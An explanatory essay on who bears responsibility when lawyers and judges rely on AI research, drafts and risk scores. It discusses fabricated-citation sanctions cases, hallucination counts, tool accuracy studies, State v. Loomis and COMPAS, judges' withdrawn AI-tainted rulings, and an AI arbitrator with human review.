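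Checking also takes up a lawyer's paid time, whereas a Level 2 driver is in the car anyway. Suppose she needs one minute to confirm that a decision exists and another fifteen to read it and judge whether it supports the argument. For twenty citations, the quick check takes twenty minutes and the full check takes more than five hours. If she could have written the whole motion herself in eight hours, proper supervision uses up about two thirds of the time the software saved.

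A firm that expects larger savings from a Level 2 tool may be counting on its lawyers to skip the full check. If so, the firm should share the responsibility for what they miss. The same problem affects a proposal to let software decide cases in the lower courts, with human judges reviewing the decisions. Valvoda and colleagues note that the proposal's advantage depends on whether reviewing a judgment is cheaper and faster than writing one.

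### Decisions that may need a person

A driverless taxi that brings someone home safely has done all that the passenger wanted. A court owes the homeowner a correct result and also reasons that she can understand and challenge, given by someone who can be held to account. Valvoda and colleagues therefore argue that ethical concerns would remain even if software matched human judges.

Valvoda and colleagues describe an early study in which a simple model predicted US Supreme Court outcomes with 70% accuracy from information such as the date, the judges' names and the lower court's decision, without using any of the legal arguments. Even a perfectly accurate version of that model would give the losing side no reason to accept the result. Newer systems can write fluent reasons, but Valvoda and colleagues are also concerned that software doesn't have to live under the law it makes, as they think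 lawmakers should.

J3016 has no criterion for legitimacy, because nobody thinks a journey is illegitimate unless a human drives. In law, the highest acceptable level of automation may depend on whose task it is. A builder who hires a firm to file a motion mostly wants to win, so legitimacy puts little limit on how far the firm may automate that work. When a judge rules on the motion, legitimacy may require a human decision, however accurate the software is.

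One proposal that Valvoda and colleagues review would replace all judges and lawyers and leave humans only the strategic part of the work. Policymakers would set a goal, such as cutting traffic accidents by 40%, and software would write and apply the rules, with few chances to appeal. Choosing the destination is enough for a taxi passenger, but a homeowner in this legal system would have no judge to tell that a rule was unfair in her case.

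## Lawyers who must check every output

A lawyer who uses AI to find cases or draft a brief usually works at Level 2, supervised automation, because she has to verify everything before she signs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report finding that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools on the job. In another survey, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

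### What the signature commits her to

In US federal courts, at least one lawyer has to sign every brief and motion. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that existing law supports the legal arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing it. Richmond (2025) considers Rule 11 by far the most prominent of the rules under which courts sanction lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI citations notorious, two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned them.

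Under Rule 11, the signer certifies only what she believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The committee that revised the rule in 1983 wrote that those circumstances may include how much time she had and whether she depended on another lawyer. In 1989 the Supreme Court read the rule as allowing sanctions only against the individual who signed, but since a 1993 amendment, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. A judge can therefore consider both the time pressure on a junior lawyer and the role of the partner who rushed her.

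Lawyers also answer to professional regulators. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its existing model rules apply to generative AI. The duty of competence requires a lawyer to understand a tool's limits and verify its output to an appropriate degree. The duty of candour requires her to correct errors, including misstatements of law and the omission of a controlling decision, before she submits anything to a court. The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that people follow them.

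The ABA expects more checking for some tasks than for others. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool by hand on a sample and found it accurate. This spot-checking is less supervision than Level 2 requires. For court filings, the ABA expects lawyers to review both the analysis and the citations.

In the leading English ruling, *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice said that lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' free database of judgments. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, just as she is responsible for a trainee's work. The court also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures",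 and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

Some US courts have considered special rules for AI. According to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed in 2023 requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had checked the AI's output. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024.

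Two large states took a similar approach in 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June, states that courts should not prohibit the use of AI to prepare papers or require lawyers to disclose it. Judges who want their own rule can adopt a model rule under which the signer certifies that she has carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains nothing fabricated.

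Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida, including people without lawyers, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and a matching rule change introduced this requirement, which replaces differing local disclosure requirements.

Elsewhere in the Florida rule, the signer vouches for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new promise about citations has no such qualifier. Taken literally, it means that a lawyer breaks the promise whenever a citation is wrong, however carefully she checked. Judges can soften this, because they may choose not to impose a sanction and must hear the signer before imposing one.

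### Cases in which nobody checked

*Ayinde* began with a homeless man's claim against a London council. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, wrote the grounds for the claim and cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had to house a person awaiting a review, when the Act only permits it to. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, had no practice of checking barristers' citations.

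The council's solicitor wrote to the centre twice to say he could not find the cases. The centre's chief executive then approved a reply that Forey had drafted, changing only "me" and "I" to "we". The reply dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the centre to pay £2,000 each.

Forey denied using AI, and nobody established where the citations came from. The High Court of Justice thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and been untruthful about it. It referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because proceedings against her alone could not deal with possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her. She said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed this.

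She was fairly clearly responsible for the citations, though her working conditions may have been poor. Five searches on a free website would have exposed them, and the centre asked her for copies several times over the following weeks. The court gave little weight to the possibility that her chambers lacked textbooks or paid databases.

A paralegal at the centre came closer to being wrongly held responsible. She had sent the "cosmetic errors" email and appeared to be its author, and the first judge could not see the internal messages showing that a barrister had written it and a solicitor had approved it. After the centre released the messages, the High Court found that she was not at fault in any way.

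The High Court dealt with a second case in the same judgment. In *Al-Haroun*, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, the claimant's side cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. A barrister saw the papers and advised against making the application, but did not point out that the citations were fake.

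The client accepted the blame and tried to clear his solicitor, but the court rejected this because a lawyer is not entitled to rely on a client for the accuracy of legal citations. Three people had handled the research and none had checked it, which left it unclear who was responsible. The court resolved this by holding the solicitor to a duty he could not pass on.

Something similar happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where two firms shared the work and neither checked an AI-generated outline. Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors* (2025) reports nine wrong citations in a ten-page brief. When the special master queried two of them, the lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with other false citations still in it. The second filing is harder to excuse than the first because the lawyers knew by then that the research was unreliable.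 They acted as if they were at Level 3 and had to deal only with what somebody had flagged.

#### How courts divide the blame between co-counsel

In the US, two sets of lawyers often work on one brief. A lawyer from another state needs the court's permission to appear and commonly works with a locally admitted lawyer, called local counsel. If the out-of-state lawyer drafts the brief and local counsel reviews it lightly, each can assume that the other has checked it.

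In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found both co-counsel at fault for false citations but fined only the lawyer who drafted the brief. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports at least eight false citations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a case in which Judge Julie Robinson fined three lawyers even though a colleague had taken responsibility for the filing. In a case described in the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court found that local counsel had failed to "meaningfully participate" despite a warning, and it assigned a percentage to that failure.

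*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* was a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi. Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time* reports that the out-of-state lawyers on both sides had used AI, one for research and the other for drafting, and that neither had verified the results. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026. Currier (2026) reproduces a news report of the penalties.

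| Case | Lawyer most to blame | Other lawyers on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $4,000 | No fine; one had to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group |
| Judge Robinson's case | $5,000, and loss of admission to the court | $3,000, $3,000 and $1,000; one lawyer paid nothing |
| *Withers* (each side) | A fine and a two-year ban from the district | $1,000 |
| Local counsel who did not take part | More than $80,000 in the other side's fees | More than $14,000 (15% of the fees) |

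Courts agree that a lawyer who only put her name on a brief still had a duty to check it, but they disagree about how severely to penalize her for failing to do so. Penalties range from nothing to $14,000, so a local lawyer cannot learn much from them about how carefully to read a colleague's draft.

Judges are less patient with lawyers who blame their subordinates. According to *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026), a federal court sanctioned a plaintiff's lawyers in March 2026 after they "resorted to a blame game", with a law clerk's mistake as one of their explanations.

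*Withers* also shows the limits of relying on opponents to find errors, since a lawyer who doesn't verify her own brief is unlikely to verify the other side's. Some courts now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal reports that in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be invented. The court did not sanction him because he had cited no false cases himself.

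### What the count of cases can and cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 2026, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His quarterly count fell that year from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, with more than five weeks left.

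The fall in quarterly cases is a change from the summer. Using the same database, Langham (2026) counted 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July, and described this as a rapid acceleration. Both descriptions can be true, since the 2026 count had already passed the 2025 total when the quarterly numbers began to fall. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem.

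None of these figures is an error rate. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly corrected or that a judge ignored. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of filings lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows.

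Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, compares about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. The rate among AI-assisted briefs could be far higher, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that a court wrote about.

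The count also provides little information about lawyers in particular, because most of the people in it represented themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of his British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. His collection also includes suspected and disputed cases.

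A fall in invented cases might partly reflect a shift to other kinds of error. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* calls wholly invented cases the easiest errors to catch.

### How often the research tools are wrong

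*Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, reports the best-known test of specialist tools, run by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford. They put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. These products search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which should make the model less likely to invent cases. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

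Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, with no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented the Supreme Court's old "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, two years after the court had overruled it. A lawyer who only confirmed that the cited case existed would have missed this error.

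LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That claim could be accurate in the narrow sense that every link led to a real document, and still mislead a buyer about what she had to check.

Those products are now outdated. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a test of legal research in which ChatGPT and three specialist tools scored between 74% and 78%. Lawyers who did the same research without generative AI scored 69%. The scores covered accuracy, the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so the shortfall is not a hallucination rate. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and newer models have come out since.

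As tools improve, a lawyer may have to supervise software that researches the average question better than she does. She can still catch an invented case by looking it up, but she is less likely to catch a subtle mistake in an area where the software is stronger than she is.

### What happens when people work with the tools

Two controlled trials give some idea of what lawyers gain from using AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 law students at the University of Minnesota do four legal tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 reduced the time the students took by between about 12% on a memo and 32% on a contract, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

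*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) repeated the exercise with newer tools and 127 students. The students did six tasks, such as analysing a complaint and writing a persuasive letter. They worked with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (a model that reasons before it answers), or with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. This time both tools improved quality significantly. Productivity, which combines quality and speed, rose in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

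Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but let some hallucinations through. Those who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. So the same kind of reviewer, with the same instructions, let through more or fewer errors depending on the tool she was given. That matters for responsibility because management usually buys a firm's software.

Neither trial measured automation bias directly. To do that, researchers would have to plant false citations in the drafts and count how many the lawyers caught, ideally with some of them short of time. The participants were also students, with no client, fee or opponent. The trials are decent evidence that AI helps people do legal work faster, but they only weakly indicate how well a busy lawyer checks AI drafts after already reviewing dozens that year.

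### Is it enough to punish the signer?

Many judges and lawyers blame the lawyer who files a case that AI invented, because she could easily have checked it. The duty to check is old and well known, and the check that would have prevented most of the notorious incidents is free. Courts also punish lawyers for how they respond when questioned about the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for both hallucinated citations and evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*).

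Deterrence has a less impressive record. *Mata* was worldwide news in 2023, but the number of US cases still rose about fourteenfold between 2024 and 2025. When the numbers started to fall, Charlotin attributed this mostly to the software. Fines are also uncertain. By Langham's figures, 97 of the 524 US cases in 2025 led to monetary sanctions, though many of the others presumably involved people without lawyers.

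A rough calculation shows which checks the threat of a fine would make worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour is checking the builder's motion, which has twenty citations. Confirming that the cases exist would cost about $100, and reading them all about $1,500. If the only penalty were a $5,000 fine, the quick check would be worth its cost once skipping it carried more than a 2% chance of being fined. For the full check, that chance would have to exceed 30%. Professional discipline and public embarrassment raise the real penalty well above $5,000, but the full check would still need a much higher chance of punishment than the quick one to be worth its cost.

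The opposing view is that firms and vendors create the conditions in which lawyers fail to check outputs. The Pennsylvania court described its sanction as a lesson for lawyers who take the easy way "hoping to meet economic and time goals". Those goals often come from a client who expects AI to halve the bill, or a partner who allows one hour for a brief that needs six.

Tool design also plays a part. In November 2026 two High Court judges criticised a senior crown prosecutor in England over an invented case, which apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Forey also suggested that she might have used AI summaries in search results without realising what they were, although the court had no evidence for this. A lawyer cannot properly supervise a tool she does not know she is using.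 This helps explain the error but is a weaker excuse for it, because she can still look up the case.

In *Beyond “Human in the Loop”*, Judge Schlegel objects that the phrase's enthusiasts treat any human oversight as sufficient and ignore the reviewer's experience. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes filings that a licensed lawyer signed but that contained none of her own analysis. A court can search for a fake case, but it cannot easily prove that the signer never thought about the argument.

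#### What the vendor owes

If a lawyer tries to recover her losses from the software company, the contract will usually favor the company. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, a typical example, require the user to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, so someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240. Large firms can negotiate better terms, and some jurisdictions restrict such limits.

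Tesla could not contract out of its duty to the two people its car hit in Key Largo. But a false citation causes financial loss rather than death, and American courts generally leave purely financial losses from a faulty product to be settled under the contract. So the company best placed to reduce a legal AI tool's error rate risks little from any one bad brief beyond losing a customer.

The client may suffer most. In *Flycatcher*, counsel kept filing false citations even while answering for earlier ones, and argued that "only" 14 out of 60 cases were hallucinations. The NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court entered a default judgment against the client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but that means paying for a second lawsuit.

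### When the sanctioned lawyer deserves it

Punishing the lawyer who signs a filing works best when the error is an invented case. She has a duty to check that the case exists, the information she needs is free, the check takes minutes, and she can refuse to sign. She is clearly responsible even if her firm is badly run, though the firm is then also at fault. The same is true of false quotations, which she can check by searching the text of the decision. None of the sanctioned lawyers described here clearly lacked the means to prevent the error.

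The answer changes when the brief cites a real case for a point the case does not support. To catch that, she has to read the case. If she had a week and chose not to, she is responsible. If a partner handed her the brief an hour before the deadline, he made the important decision. Rule 11 allows a court to consider how little time she had and to sanction the partner or the firm. A court that fines only her because she signed the brief makes her a moral crumple zone.

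Omissions are even harder to catch. The ABA expects the lawyer to notice when a draft leaves out a controlling decision, but to do that she would have to repeat the research the firm bought the software to avoid. If the firm gave her no time for that and forbade her to bill for it, whoever set those terms is mainly responsible for the missing case. A judge can find out who that was by asking for the firm's AI policy and the hours it allowed for the brief.

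## Judges who decide with AI scores and drafts

Courts tend to treat a judge who uses AI like a driver at Level 1 or 2. The software supplies a score, a summary or a draft, but the judge still decides, because she is free to reject it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports that the German justice ministry also holds that AI may only support a human, who must make the final decision and answer for it personally.

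A judge who is free to reject an AI output may still accept it without examining it. Buocz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Court*, warned that judges who get help from AI may give up decisions without anyone noticing. Such a judge would still count as a Level 2 supervisor, because the level depends only on her assigned role. To tell whether she has delegated the decision, we need to know what she could learn about the output and what she did with it.

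### The COMPAS score in *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, on terms that still let the judge consider them at sentencing.

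Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview, compares him with data on other offenders, and rates three risks from 1 to 10: offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

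The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five on supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, on three grounds. The Supreme Court rejected all of them:

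- *Accuracy.* Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how COMPAS had weighed his answers. The court replied that he could check the answers themselves, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong.
- *An individual sentence.* COMPAS predicts how groups behave, much as a car insurer does with groups of drivers. The court agreed that a sentence determined by a score might be unlawful, but held that a judge could weigh a score along with other factors.
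- *Gender.* COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS scores at sentencing 7–0, with two concurring opinions (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

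Any report containing a score must now carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
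- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections officials who decide on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply because, for many defendants, the only alternative to community supervision is prison. A judge who uses a score to help decide whether supervision is safe is therefore also using it to help decide whether to imprison the defendant, which the court prohibited.

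### How the judge's final say saved the sentence

At a later hearing, the trial judge said that he had used the COMPAS scores only to corroborate what he already thought, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". It upheld the sentence despite the formula's secrecy and the lack of a Wisconsin study, because a human had made the decision for other reasons.

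That puts a lot of weight on one judge's account of his own thinking, which he gave after the defendant had challenged him. He may well have been right, but nobody can rerun the sentencing without the scores to check. The scores were also weaker corroboration than they seemed, because COMPAS bases them largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted against Loomis.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it. Relying on a score means depending on it, while considering it means weighing it with everything else. The distinction makes sense, but a judge could write the same sentencing remarks either way.

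Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that her own court had struggled to understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet the majority had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

Studies of COMPAS's accuracy disagreed. One in New York put it at 71%. A 2007 review for California's prison system found little evidence that the tool predicted re-offending, while a 2010 study for the same system found that the general score met the usual standard but the violence score did not. Critics think the court should have stopped at these findings, and *Algorithmic Injustice* calls the ruling a failure to protect due process. The court did point out that judges without scores often rely on intuition, which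 nobody has validated either.

A Level 2 driver can see whether the car is drifting out of its lane, but a judge has no comparable way to check a "high risk" score. If she sends the defendant to prison, she will never learn what he would have done if free, so errors that put people in prison go undetected.

The judge in *Loomis* had to decide and could ignore the scores, but he lacked the information to tell whether they were right. He wasn't in a moral crumple zone, though, because nobody made him answer for them. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, and the appeal court deferred to him. Northpointe was not a party to the case. Responsibility was therefore diffuse even though the judge was identifiable, and only Loomis stood to suffer if the scores were wrong.

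### What judges do with risk scores

Field studies mostly find that judges often ignore scores, though the usual worry is that they will follow them without thinking. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with a risk tool in about 10% of cases, and judges seem to disagree with such tools more often than that.

Since 2011, judges in Kentucky have had to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared bail decisions before and after the change. Judges set bail differently, but releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

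Virginia uses a risk score to identify people convicted of certain non-violent crimes who could safely be given an alternative to prison. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020), judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for one. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones, but found no robust evidence that re-offending fell as a result.

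Part of the explanation in Virginia is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rates as risky. This leniency may be justified, because a 19-year-old may be more likely to re-offend than a 40-year-old but also less to blame. The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly said that a sentence has purposes, such as retribution, that COMPAS was not designed to address.

Other results favour the tools. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated the results of letting it decide them. With the same number of people in jail, it could have cut the failures that bail is meant to prevent, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures. The algorithm decided alone in the simulation, so the results don't show what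 would happen if judges could overrule it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm did not have and to react less to dramatic events.

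In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received a pretrial risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the assessment alone would have done worse than the judge.

Experiments suggest that people also apply the same score unequally. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges an invented case, with or without risk information. The information made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour. Even when shown a risk-assessment tool's prediction, they were less accurate than the tool and could not tell when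 it was wrong. These participants were not judges, so the experiment with judges deserves more weight.

Judges have therefore not handed their decisions over to risk scores. They follow some scores and override others, and in at least one place most of them chose badly. How far this applies to AI drafts is uncertain. A judge still has to turn a score into a decision, whereas a draft already contains the decision and the reasons, and rejecting it means more work for her.

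### Court rulings with invented material

Two federal judges issued rulings with AI errors in the summer of 2025 and then withdrew them. One, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had ruled in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer wrote that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations, some attributed to the defendants, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

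In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual rounds of review. He had already banned such use, but only orally, and has since put the ban in writing.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors in his order of 20 July 2025. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited sworn statements by four people who may not exist.

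Wingate (2025) gave much the same explanation as Neals. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and somebody had posted the draft before anyone reviewed it. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". In both cases, staff used the AI but the judges signed the rulings (The Washington Times, 2025).

If the judges' accounts are right, nobody supervised these drafts, so the original errors are weak evidence of how well judges review AI text. The corrected version of Wingate's order is better evidence, because his chambers prepared it after the state had pointed out errors, and it still cited an appeal court case that does not exist. The lawyers in *Lacey* had made the same mistake when they refiled their brief.

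Wingate's case went to the Fifth Circuit on appeal. At the hearing, a judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had faced nearly the same question about COMPAS and accepted the trial judge's assurance.

The Fifth Circuit was less trusting, and on 22 October 2026 it cancelled Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". It also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the AI errors were not its only reason. The two courts' decisions can be partly reconciled, since a sentencing judge may lawfully consider a risk score but no judge may rely on an invented case.

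The ruling imposed no sanction on Judge Henry Wingate. In practice, it affected the teachers, students and others who had sued, who had no part in drafting the order, because Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* quotes Senator Charles Grassley, who argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people.

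Judges disagree about what to do next. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors said courts would gain more by embracing the technology than by banning it as Neals did. A ban does little unless somebody also checks the work, since people can break it, as Neals's intern did. Wingate's new procedure seems more useful. A second law clerk reviews every draft before the judge sees it, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites, which should expose any case that does not exist.

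### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, built an AI arbitrator on OpenAI's models and launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing.

Techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* describes a system that takes the parties through their dispute and drafts a decision on who should win and why. Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, wants the system to confirm with each side that it has understood the facts, and to rule on every issue they raise. A human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes an award.

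The reviewer has a Level 2 job but works in better conditions than the judge in *Loomis*. There are no witnesses to assess, so she can read everything the system read and check the draft's reasons against the documents. The parties, who know the dispute best and have money at stake, can correct the facts before anyone decides. Unlike a criminal defendant, they also chose this procedure.

The arbitrator's review of an AI draft is close to the last one, because American courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. An ordinary legal mistake is usually not enough. Since the savings depend on quick reviews, anyone assessing the system should ask how long reviewers spend on each draft and how often they change who wins. If reviewers never change the outcome, either the system is extremely good or the review is a formality.

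### Is help worse than open delegation?

One argument in legal scholarship is that AI assistance can do more harm in court than openly handing a task to the software. Its first step is to sort the uses of AI in court into six degrees of involvement. The last column of this table adds the kind of error a judge might miss.

| Degree | Example | What the judge might miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work before and after the decision | A chatbot tells people how to file a claim | Little that affects the outcome |
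| 2. Organising the case | Software transcribes a hearing | A wrong word, though people in the room can correct it |
| 3. Summarising | The judge reads three pages instead of a 300-page expert report | A passage that the summary left out |
| 4. Detecting and predicting | A tool finds similar cases or scores a defendant's risk | Why the tool gave that result |
| 5. Answering questions about the case | The judge asks whether a manufacturer is liable on these facts | A rule that the tool applied wrongly |
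| 6. Drafting the decision | The tool writes a judgment, or several to choose from | An outcome that no draft proposed |

COMPAS belongs at the fourth degree and the AI arbitrator at the sixth. Wingate described his clerk's use of Perplexity as pulling together information from the case file, which sounds like the third, but the result was a draft ruling. The degrees overlap, and a judge can easily move up a degree without deciding to.

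From the third degree on, the software begins to affect the substance of the decision. The argument is that human review fails here for reasons that training won't fix. People expect a machine to reason as they do, so they look for the wrong mistakes. Errors are hardest to catch in work that people do badly themselves, which is the work they most want help with. Like drivers who supervise automation, judges also lose attention and skill, and they end up signing decisions that the software has made.

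If judges simply follow AI scores and drafts, the result would be worse than openly delegating decisions to software, because the public gets the risks of automated decisions without the testing that would normally come first. A legislature that wanted software to decide cases by itself would have to pass a law, and people would demand proof that the software worked. A court can adopt the same software as an aid without either step, because the judge is supposed to catch its mistakes.

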